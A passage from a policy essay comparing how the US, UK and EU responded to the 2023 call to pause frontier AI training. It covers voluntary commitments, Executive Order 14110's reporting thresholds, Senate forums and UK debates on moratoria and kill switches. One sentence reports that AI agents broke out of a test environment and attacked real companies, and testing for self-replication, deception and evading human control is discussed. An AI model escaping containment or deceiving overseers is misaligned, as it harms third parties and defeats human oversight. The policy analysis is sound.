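Rather than call for a pause, Biden told the executives that they had a fundamental responsibility to make sure their products were safe "before they are deployed or made public". Harris spoke after the meeting of the companies' "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility", according to WilmerHale's *White House Announces Initiatives to Promote “Responsible” AI Innovation* (2023). Both treated AI as a product. Governments have long regulated product safety by letting makers build what they like but forbidding them to sell anything dangerous. The signatories of the pause letter, however, feared that a company might lose control of a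 model, which could happen before anyone sold it.

A senior official had explained the administration's thinking to reporters the evening before, on a background call that the White House later published. The official said that to seize the benefits of AI, "we have to start by managing the risks", and that dealing with the harms of existing systems would also provide the basis for responding to "much more powerful technologies" later. That second claim is plausible for some dangers, such as security flaws, because people who learn to test current models for them will be better at testing later ones. It is less convincing for dangers that appear only in more capable models, because nobody can practise on them in advance.

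When a reporter asked about AI going "haywire", the official listed risks to safety and security, civil rights, privacy, trust in democracy, and jobs, but did not mention loss of control over AI itself. Another reporter asked whether the administration trusted companies to check their own products after its experience with social media. The official answered that the new generation of AI would demand "responsible behavior from all parties", but did not say that the administration trusted the companies.

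When asked about the EU's faster progress on regulation, the official said "we don't see this as a race". The official also mentioned close cooperation through the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, which the twelve had asked to prepare a summit.

The White House announced new measures with the meeting but did not ask any company to stop training. The government would spend $140 million on seven new AI research institutes, and several companies would let thousands of people test their models that August at DEF CON, a hacker convention. These measures would have been compatible with a pause, and the signatories had also wanted more public research and outside testing.

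### The voluntary commitments

On 21 July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the administration. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text of the commitments is in its *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

Where the commitments concerned particular models, they covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". GPT-4 was the first example of that frontier, followed by Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. The companies had therefore drawn almost the same line as the pause letter, and they left it just as vague, with no measure of power. Above that line the signatories had wanted training to stop. The companies promised to do the following:

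- test models inside and outside the company before major public releases
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect the weights (the parameters) of unreleased models from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what models can and cannot do
- give priority to research on risks to society
- develop and deploy frontier AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change

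The testing commitment was ambitious for a voluntary document. Testers were to consider whether a model could help someone make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, control physical systems or copy itself. Self-copying is close to the loss of control that the signatories feared. But the companies promised these tests only for public releases, so a company could train a model and use it internally without running them.

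The text also does not specify any test result that would oblige the companies to withhold a model or stop training its successor. They agreed to look for dangers and, where responsible, to publish what they found. Under the eighth commitment, they also agreed to develop frontier AI, which meant continuing the work that the signatories wanted to interrupt.

The administration described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulations covered much the same issues. In September eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Palantir's chief technology officer had argued against a pause in April. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls the pledges a "bridge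 to government action".

The White House's September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), changed the scope from models that surpass GPT-4 and its peers to models more powerful than the company's own previous best. Under the new wording, IBM could not release its strongest model yet without special testing, even if that model did not surpass GPT-4 and its peers.

Wang and colleagues later scored 16 companies, including Apple, which joined in July 2024, on how well they had kept the eight commitments. They used 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on what each company had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

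Protection of model weights, the commitment that bore most directly on Matheny's worry about stolen models, had the lowest average score, at 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. These scores do not prove that security was poor, because Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its defences. Some signatories also developed few models of their own and had little to protect. But with so little disclosed, the public could not tell whether the companies' security was good.

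Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of the scheme, because the commitments were vague and nobody set up a way to monitor them. They also warned that public pledges can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. A government that relies on pledges in place of a pause needs to know whether companies are keeping them.

### Executive Order 14110

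Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, came much closer to regulation. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) uses the Defense Production Act to make companies report large AI projects, as Matheny had asked the government to do in April.

The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could also serve dangerous ends. Each company had to tell the government about:

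- any training under way or planned, and how it was protecting that training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were secured
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done about any problems

Until the government issued its own testing standards, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether their AI models could help people develop biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities, influence events, or replicate themselves. Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

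The order also set numerical thresholds, which the pause letter had not. Until the Commerce Department chose other criteria, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The lower threshold reflects a worry that a fairly small model could be dangerous if it specialised in biology. For clusters, the threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. At that rate, a cluster would need about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. The order would therefore have alerted the government to clusters that could train a reportable model within weeks, whether or not their owners had said they planned to.

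Prabhakar had doubted that there was a single plug. Seven months later the government was asking where all the big ones were.

However, the order's threshold was high. A company could have used five times the 10^25 FLOP threshold that PauseAI later chose without having to report it under the order. Someone who mainly wanted to keep the burden on industry low would see this as a strength.

Section 4.2 of the order required companies to report their training plans, but they could start training without waiting for a reply, and the Commerce Department had no power to refuse. Companies also had to describe how they secured model weights, but the order did not require any particular level of security. This may be partly because Biden invoked the Defense Production Act to ensure the "continuous availability" of safe and reliable AI, and a law meant to secure the supply of something is an awkward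 basis for stopping its production.

In other parts of the order, the administration considered that the government might one day need to control training itself. Biden directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their computers. He also gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to assess whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Secretary was to recommend ways of regulating or overseeing the "training, deployment, publication, or use" of the models concerned.

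Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 executive actions that he cancelled together. His stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and regulation in general, and did not mention AI. Wang and colleagues noted that the companies' voluntary commitments outlasted the order because nobody had undone them.

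### The Senate's forums and the $32 billion

The White House had said from the start that it wanted bipartisan legislation, which, unlike an executive order, a later president could not cancel alone. In the Senate, four members took up the effort: Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, his fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich, and the Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds.

In the autumn of 2023 the four held nine "AI Insight Forums", private meetings with executives, researchers and civil rights advocates. Schumer opened the first by asking whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. "Every single person raised their hands," he told reporters, according to Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says*. Opinions differed on what that role should be and on a proposal from Blumenthal and Hawley for a new agency to license some kinds of AI.

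Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, attended. He compared AI rules to the long fight over seat belts and described a gradual process in which officials would first try to understand the technology, then propose rules, hear objections from industry and arrive at "sort of consensus". He said the intent was not "jumping into the deep end and making rules". This process did not strictly contradict the letter's call for a pause, because companies could stop training while it continued, but without a pause it offered no protection from whatever they trained in the meantime.

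Young's reasoning was closer to the signatories'. He said that without regulation, the incentives favoured companies that released models quickly. He also said some companies were holding back advanced models until the government had rules in place. If so, these companies had already accepted a small pause on releasing models, though not on training them.

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its conclusions in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* on 15 May 2024. Its main request was for "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation" as soon as possible. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, the commission's former chairman and a former head of Google, had suggested the same sum at the first forum.

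The senators were much less definite about rules. They suggested that committees consider a ban on uses such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people's behaviour, but proposed no specific legislation, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* found few calls for explicit guardrails and described the document as a further sign of how far the United States and the EU had diverged.

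Everyone at the first forum had accepted that government had a role, but more than a year after the pause letter, the senators leading the work had a spending target and no bill. This is a serious problem for the view that regulation could replace a pause. An official who had rejected a pause in 2023 because regulation was coming could have cited little progress in Congress. The senators' roadmap may still have been sensible policy, and some of the money could have gone to safety research.

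### What the measures required of a company

The table compares requests in the pause letter with the two American measures and with what the twelve members of the European Parliament sought.

| The pause letter | Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Letter of the twelve, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | No stop | No stop; report training above 10^26 operations | No stop; other countries should show restraint |
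| Safety protocols with outside audits | Internal and external tests before major public releases | Report red-team results; government to write testing guidelines | Rules for foundation models; companies to do more on safety |
| Track capable systems and computing power | Share information on risks | Report planned training and large clusters | More transparency towards regulators |
| Watermarks for synthetic material | Yes, for sound and images | Government to study methods and label its own content | Not mentioned |
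| New regulatory authority | None; pledges to last until regulation replaces them | Existing departments collect reports | Use the AI Act; hold a summit |

The administration had taken up much of the letter's second list, the policies the signatories wanted alongside the pause, but not the pause in any form. Neither American measure forbade a training run in advance, and the twelve did not ask for a rule that would.

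Suppose OpenAI had wanted to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in February 2024. A conditional halt would have required it to wait until the condition was met. The voluntary commitments would have allowed it to begin at once and test the model before releasing it. The executive order would also have required it to report its plans, security measures and test results to the government. If those tests had shown that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the government would have learned of it, but neither the commitments nor the reporting duty specified what anyone had to do next.

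Whether this matters depends on when the danger begins. If models do harm mainly once the public can use them, good tests before release could protect people about as well as a pause, with much less disruption, as long as someone can block a release. Neither document gave anyone that power. If the danger begins earlier, because someone can steal the weights or because the company cannot control its own model, tests before release come too late. Apart from the companies' own promise to protect their weights, the only part of either document that dealt with this earlier danger was the duty to describe security measures.

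Timing is the other difficulty. A six-month pause from 22 March 2023 would have ended on 22 September, more than five weeks before Biden signed the order, and the first compulsory reports were not due until late January 2024. Supporters of regulation can also use these dates to argue that a six-month pause would have ended before the rules were ready, since an order that only required companies to report information took seven months to write. The companies would then have resumed training with little changed.

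The signatories can reasonably reply that a pause would make delay harmful to the companies. While training continues, a company loses nothing when legislators take another year, and it may prefer the delay. If companies had needed safety rules before they could restart, they would have had a strong reason to help write them quickly. That could have produced better rules, or weak ones that the companies drafted for their own convenience. Either way, the Senate would have found it harder to spend the autumn on private forums and publish a spending target the following May.

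### Reporting as preparation for a halt

The best defence of the White House's approach is that it was building what a later halt would need. To stop a training run, a government needs to know who is training large models, where the computers are, how secure the models are and what they can do. A conditional halt also needs tests to show whether the condition has been met. The executive order dealt with each of these, if imperfectly. Booker was right when he told the Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023 that no body existed to enforce a pause, and the order's reporting duties would have been a reasonable place for such a body to start.

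On this view, the order was compatible with a later pause. An official could have opposed stopping in 2023, on the ground that nobody had found a dangerous model, and still wanted the government to be able to stop development later. Altman took a similar position at the same hearing. The order would have made the government only slightly less dependent on the companies to report alarming findings, because the companies still ran the tests and wrote the reports, and Section 4.2 provided for no inspectors.

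This defence works only if the preparations last. The reporting system was supposed to become useful when models grew more dangerous, perhaps years later, but Trump revoked the executive order behind it after fifteen months. The Biden administration had chosen an executive order so that it could act without waiting for Congress, which also made the policy easy for the next president to remove. A pause by executive order would have been just as fragile, so the weakness came from relying on an executive order rather than from choosing reporting over a pause.

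The Trump administration later returned to part of the idea with a June 2026 executive order that encourages developers to give the government, and some operators of critical infrastructure, access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a classified process will decide which models the order covers, based on their cyber capabilities. This tests for danger more directly than measuring computation does, but no one can apply the test until the model exists.

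The law firm Crowell & Moring considers Trump's new order broader than Biden's because Biden's did not encourage companies to hand over the models themselves (*Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*). With a month's access, government testers could look for dangers that a company had missed or played down. But Biden's order required companies to report before training, while Trump's is voluntary and takes effect when a company has trained its model and is preparing to sell it.

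## Study the risk before legislating: the United Kingdom

The British government also let training continue, but for a different reason. Its ministers argued that nobody yet understood frontier models well enough to write good law about them. They wanted the state to hire its own experts, test the models and legislate once it knew what the dangers were. Conservative ministers took this position in 2023, and Labour ministers have largely kept to it since taking power in July 2024.

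The case for studying the risk first is strong. Legislators who write rules before they understand the risk may burden harmless products and miss dangerous ones, and Parliament can take years to correct a mistake. A team of testers can start within months and change its methods as the technology changes. Legislators could also use its findings to decide what a law needs to cover. But the approach works only if ministers are willing to act on those findings.

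### Two written answers to the pause letter

On 30 March 2023, the day after the pause letter made the news, an MP asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology whether it would respond. Paul Scully, a junior minister, replied on 17 April. He did not mention stopping or delaying the training of AI in his five-paragraph written answer.

He began by saying that some of the letter's signatures might not be genuine and that some researchers whose work the signatories cited had "apparently raised concerns". He also noted that the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government".

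False signatures are a good reason to doubt the number of signatories, but they have no bearing on whether a pause was a good idea. Scully did not say which names were in doubt or what the researchers objected to. His remark about the addressee is correct but incomplete. The signatories wrote first to the laboratories, but they also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop, and one leading laboratory, DeepMind, was in London. Scully praised DeepMind as an example of responsible innovation.

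Scully mainly argued that the government was already doing much of what the signatories wanted. On 29 March it had published a policy white paper on regulating AI. The government planned a central team to monitor future risks, which he said was "aligned with the calls to action" in the letter.

Michelle Donelan, the Science Secretary, had summarised the white paper for the chair of the House of Commons science committee on the day it came out. As Donelan (2023), in *Publication of AI Regulation White Paper*, explained, existing regulators would apply five principles:

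- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning ways to challenge a decision and put it right

The principles would have no legal force at first, though she thought regulators might later need a statutory duty to have "due regard" to them.

Donelan's approach overlaps only slightly with the letter's second list. The signatories wanted new regulatory authorities, government tracking of large pools of computing power, and auditing and certification. Donelan relied on existing regulators, offered technical standards and voluntary guidance, and did not mention tracking computing power. She contrasted her approach with "rigid approaches taken elsewhere". Scully could call the two documents aligned only by leaving out the letter's opening request for a pause. The twelve members of the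 European Parliament had done much the same that day, endorsing the letter's "core message" without that request.

A parliamentarian asked the Foreign Office whether the government planned to seek a six-month pause in advanced AI through the United Nations Security Council, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. The Foreign Office repeated that the letter was not addressed to the UK, and agreed that "a collaborative approach, including with our international partners" was fundamental to dealing with AI risk. It did not mention the Security Council, and it neither accepted nor rejected a pause.

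The government should have given a better answer to the question. The United States, China and Britain are all permanent members of the Security Council. Senator Rounds had said he wanted evidence that China would stop too, and a British diplomat could have raised the matter there. The Foreign Office might have answered that China would refuse, that the United States would refuse, or that nobody could check compliance. Any of these answers would have shown supporters of a pause which obstacle to work on. Without one, they could not tell whether the government thought a pause was unwise or just thought it couldn't be achieved.

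### From a taskforce to the Bletchley summit

Scully also mentioned the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government body that he said would "strengthen UK capability" in a way that fitted British values. That aim sounds as much like industrial policy as safety policy, but by the end of the year the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, whose staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities and do safety research.

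The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, explained the policy in a speech on 26 October 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) quotes him as saying that the government would not "rush to regulate". His ultimate goal was for countries to work together to ensure that AI systems were "safe before they are released". Like Biden, he was concerned with the release of products to the public rather than the training that comes before. He also denied that safety and growth were in conflict. "The future of AI is safe AI", he said, and he expected leadership on safety to bring Britain jobs and investment.

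In November Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. According to the department, 28 countries and the EU agreed in the Bletchley Declaration to share responsibility for reducing the risks of frontier AI and to collaborate on research. Leading developers agreed to let governments test their most powerful models. The companies also published their safety policies, as Donelan had asked.

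This was a lot to achieve in a few months. A government that can examine a model before release no longer has to rely on the company's account of what the model can do, as the Biden White House largely had to. But companies could refuse access, and nothing agreed at the summit required anyone to stop training, whatever the tests found.

### The case against early law

On 13 December 2023, Donelan gave the fullest defence of waiting to legislate, in evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (transcribed in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). The government had just left AI out of the King's Speech, which sets out the bills for a session of Parliament, and the committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked why.

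Donelan said that every country would have to legislate eventually, but none had "a full handle on exactly what the risks are". The government would "properly understand the risks before we lurch to legislate". Her strongest argument was that even a bill introduced that morning would come too late for the next set of models, which she expected within six months, because a British law takes about a year on average to pass. The new institute could test those models when they arrived. She added that officials in Brussels had told her the EU's AI Office would not be fully working for two to three years.

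The government had said in its own white paper that it expected to give regulators a duty to have regard to the five principles. Clark asked Donelan how a one-clause bill to create that duty would stifle innovation. She replied that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on only that aspect of AI, but did not identify any harm the bill would have done.

In February 2024 her department published its response to the consultation on the white paper. Ministers now accepted that every country would ultimately need "some mandatory measures". They warned that acting before they understood the risks would deprive the country of some of AI's benefits and leave it less able to adapt to new dangers. They said they would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do", but gave no date. A footnote cites the pause letter as an example of how leading figures had urged governments to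 respond to the pace of development.

Yet ministers already knew much about where the law fell short. The department acknowledged that many regulators "can struggle to enforce existing rules" on developers of the most powerful systems, and that these developers had the least clear legal responsibilities of anyone. It also made a case for binding requirements on that small number of companies, but had not decided to start drafting them.

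The EU's experience partly supports Donelan's view that an early law would have been a bad one. A British law modelled on the early AI Act would have had the same gap for general-purpose models. But the EU found the gap while its law was still a draft, so it could amend the draft to close it.

Her argument also works better against detailed rules than against a simple legal power. Legislators need to know a lot about testing to tell a company how to test whether its model could help with biological weapons. They need to know much less to require a company to hand over its model for testing, or to allow a minister to suspend a training run. They would still have to define which models to cover, but Biden's officials had done that in October with a compute threshold.

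A pause requires even less knowledge, because it is meant to give people time to learn. Donelan wanted Parliament to wait because she believed nobody fully understood the risks, while the signatories of the pause letter wanted companies to stop because they believed nobody could understand or reliably control the most powerful models. Which conclusion is better depends on which mistake would be easier to undo. If a needless halt would reduce growth somewhat but a dangerous model could do permanent damage, it makes more sense to stop while the risks are poorly understood. If the damage would be limited and repairable, it makes more sense to carry on and learn from what goes wrong. Donelan spoke to the committee about the harm of stifling innovation, but did not compare it with the harm of acting too late.

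### Labour's promise of binding rules

Labour campaigned in the 2024 election on ending the wait for legislation. Its manifesto committed the party to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Donelan's department had said that similar regulation would eventually be necessary.

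No bill had appeared by January 2026, when Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, raised the promise in the House of Lords. Parliament's official record, Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), records his complaint that eighteen months had passed without draft legislation or the consultation that was supposed to precede it. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister in the science department, answered that existing regulators were already acting and that ministers "do not speculate on legislation" ahead of future sessions. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that July. In September, Mondaq's legal commentary *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* still reported no progress on a government bill.

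Labour moved much faster on growth. In its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, it promised more computing infrastructure, support for start-ups and investment in skills, according to a minister's summary in Lords questions on 22 January 2026. Lord Leong, speaking for the government in the Lords on 3 February 2026, said it had met 38 of its 50 commitments under the plan within a year (Hansard, 2026). In February 2025 the government also declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.

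The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a name that suggests a narrower interest in crime and national security. Its staff still worked on loss of control over AI, the subject that most worried the signatories of the pause letter. Lloyd told the Lords in January 2026 that one of the institute's priorities was tracking abilities that could help AI "evade human control". The institute was also supporting a £15 million fund for research on aligning AI with human intentions.

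### The Lords ask for a moratorium

On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. The debate that followed gave ministers their clearest opportunity to accept or reject the idea (Hansard, 2026).

Several peers supported Hunt, while others objected mainly on practical grounds. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher (a member of no party), had talked to colleagues at the institute and concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because President Trump would not regulate AI and would probably obstruct others who tried. Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservative front bench, feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first if the West stopped.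 Hunt had asked for an international moratorium, but Markham, like American senators in 2023, responded by arguing against a "one-sided moratorium".

Replying for the government, Lloyd said that existing regulators would regulate most AI at the point of use. She said the institute had tested more than 30 models in close collaboration with the laboratories, and "we think this is the best way to proceed". She said she could not speculate about further legislation. She did not use the word "moratorium". She also did not confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence, as Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer on the other side of the debate, had requested.

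She came closest to answering at the end, when she said Britain aimed to lead the world in "the development and deployment of AI" and that this would "keep us safest of all". A country could in principle lead in ordinary AI while seeking a ban on superintelligence, so this was not quite a refusal, but it gave listeners no reason to expect Britain to propose a moratorium.

Clement-Jones had already objected that rules at the point of use assume somebody controls the system and can obey them. Such rules work for a hospital that uses a model to read scans, but if a system became too capable for anyone to control, he argued, it would be too late to regulate how people used it. Lloyd said the institute was studying loss of control, but she did not say how a regulator of hospitals or banks could prevent it.

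### What finding would justify a stop?

Research can inform a decision only if some possible result would change it. A doctor who will prescribe the same drug whatever a blood test shows has no medical reason to order the test. Similarly, a government that studies frontier models before deciding whether to restrain them needs some idea of which findings would lead it to do so. It could start with a rough idea and revise it later.

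No minister in these answers, debates and policy papers named a finding that would lead the government to seek a halt. In its February 2024 consultation response, the department said countries would want binding rules, a milder step, if AI capabilities continued to grow exponentially and voluntary measures were "deemed incommensurate to the risk". It did not say who would make that judgement or by what measure.

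Lord Leong came closer when he told the Lords on 3 February 2026 that the institute tested models "against clear red lines, including autonomous self-replication and deception". Crossing a red line usually has consequences, but Leong described none. According to Lloyd, the institute passes its findings to the companies, which use them to strengthen their safeguards, and shares evidence of the most serious risks with the Home Office and other security bodies. If testers found that a model could copy itself onto new servers without human help, the company might well fix the problem, but neither minister claimed any power to make it stop training if it did not.

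There are reasonable arguments against announcing a trigger. The science of testing is young, so ministers might pick a measure that soon proved meaningless. Companies that submit their models voluntarily might also become less willing to do so if a bad result could shut them down. But that reluctance would be a reason to make the tests compulsory, as Tarassenko suggested the government consider.

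Britain also has a well-known precedent for limiting research early. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to examine the ethics of human embryology. Her committee proposed that scientists should not experiment on embryos beyond fourteen days. Hunt told the Lords that scientists at the time could keep embryos alive for only two days. Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, asked Lloyd to set up a similar commission on superintelligence, because she worried that the institute was working out what AI does and not what it *should* do. Lloyd replied that the institute's approach was "bearing great fruit". The precedent shows that a government can settle a limit before it has complete knowledge, although an embryo's age is far easier to measure than whether an AI system is deceptive.

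By September 2026 ministers were facing much blunter questions. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked real companies that summer, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for the industry to slow down. Angela Rayner, the housing secretary, told the radio station LBC that companies had a duty of care. When pressed on whether Britain would support a slower pace, she said, "That will be a matter for the AI Security Institute". Rayner was handing the decision back to the institute, but it only gives advice, and ministers were waiting for its evidence before deciding what to do.

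The same month, the government declined to support a private member's bill to ban superintelligence, though more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to back it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). It also rejected Clement-Jones's proposal for a legal power to shut down a malfunctioning model in an emergency. A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*).

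Donelan had wanted to wait because the government did not know enough, whereas the spokesperson said that Britain could not achieve much alone. The spokesperson's point is fair, since most frontier technology comes from the United States and China, as the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, pointed out in LBC's *UK will ‘heed the warnings’ about AI risks*. But more testing cannot remove this objection, however alarming the results. It calls for diplomacy, which Hunt had requested. It is also a poor reason to reject an emergency power altogether, because such a power might still stop a model running in a British data centre, even if it could not stop one abroad.

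Even the testing depended on the goodwill of others. In the autumn the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was examining the latest models, including Google's Gemini. According to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, this followed the reversal of a White House ban on British access to the newest American models, a reversal Narayan had lobbied for. A government that postpones legislation until it has studied the models has a problem if a foreign government can block its access to them. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British protection against AI risks. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), covers statutory powers for access to models, controls on training and a "power to stop".

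In a letter to the prime minister, which the government published on 30 November, the institute's staff wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they remained "highly uncertain". They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The signatories of the pause letter had made a similar claim in March 2023, but this one came from a government body that had spent three years examining the models, with a budget about eight times that of its American counterpart.

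Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI might improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would have four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI away from bad actors. He did not announce a halt or ask AI companies for one. On the same day, Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

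Burnham's decision is defensible. The institute's warning was heavily qualified, and a halt in Britain alone would have left the American laboratories free to continue. An international agreement is the right remedy for that, and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until the G20 leaders met in November 2027. Under his first guardrail, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong "and step in", but he did not say what should cause them to do so. The institute had a chance to suggest an answer in the proposals for international standards it was to publish before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

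## Winning the technology comes first: the Paris summit and the Trump administration

The United States and Britain both declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Vice President JD Vance had told the delegates that holding AI back was the main danger. Most of the officials who rejected a pause in 2023 had objected to practical problems with it, such as the risk that China would carry on or the lack of any plan for the six months. Vance's objection would apply even if every country stopped together.

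In March 2023, Vance, then a senator, was inclined to agree with people like Elon Musk who urged caution, though he never endorsed a pause. By 2025, he thought governments were already too cautious.

### Vance in Paris

Vance spoke on 11 February, three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. In his *Remarks* (2025), he began by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He thought conferences on new technology were often too risk averse, and that no breakthrough he had seen called so clearly for the opposite attitude.

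He said American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He also said American AI would be free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of censorship, and that the administration would make sure AI created jobs for American workers.

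US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He said that restricting AI development now would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. He compared AI's potential with that of the steam engine, and warned that this new industrial revolution would never happen if overregulation deterred people from taking risks.

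Vance did not mention the pause letter, so he rejected its request only by implication. His examples of harmful regulation were two EU laws, the Digital Services Act, which governs online content, and the GDPR, which protects privacy. Neither was written to limit the training of frontier models. He spoke at length about the burdens of regulation but said almost nothing about which AI dangers might justify it.

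Near the end he described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". The comparison fits the danger of misuse, since a government can try to keep a weapon from its enemies. But a sword's owner can control it, so the comparison leaves out the danger that most worried the signatories of the pause letter, that nobody would be able to control an AI system at all.

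Vance then conceded that not all safety concerns "go out the window", but added that "focus matters". In *Emergency blog post*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage called this concession in some respects stronger than the leaked summit statement, because Vance had at least acknowledged that there was something to worry about. Vance did not say which concerns should remain or what his government would do about them.

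The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech for rejecting regulation based on the precautionary principle, under which governments act against possible harms without waiting for proof. The think tank preferred "permissionless innovation", in which developers don't need prior approval. The pause letter's signatories wanted developers to show that their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt, whereas Vance put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to restrict those systems.

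The administration had already begun to act on this view in January, when it rescinded the previous government's safety initiatives as obstacles to American innovation (Davies, 2025, *'Devoid of any meaning'*, Euronews). Vance said that, following the president's recent executive order on AI, officials were writing an action plan that would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime".

### The European leaders and their money

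President Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the summit with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, wanted to attract investment. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that France announced commitments of more than €109 billion over the next few years. Macron joked that while his American friend said "drill, baby, drill", AI companies could "plug, baby, plug" in France because of its nuclear power stations.

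Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe. Companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion of this through a separate initiative, and InvestAI was to add the remaining €50 billion. The total was a target, and it included a new €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025).

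In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, von der Leyen (2025) described the gigafactories as infrastructure "to train very large models". She compared them to CERN, the European physics laboratory, where researchers from many countries share one enormous machine. The twelve members of the European Parliament had asked her in 2023 for a summit on controlling very powerful AI. She was now offering to help pay for the computers to train it.

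She defended the EU's AI Act as a single set of safety rules for 450 million people and said that "safety is in the interest of business", but she also promised to cut red tape. Macron also defended regulation, saying "We need these rules for AI to move forward", as quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Stieffatre, writing for the news service Agence Europe, reported that he called for a "framework of trust" to protect privacy and creativity and prevent the use of AI for mass control.

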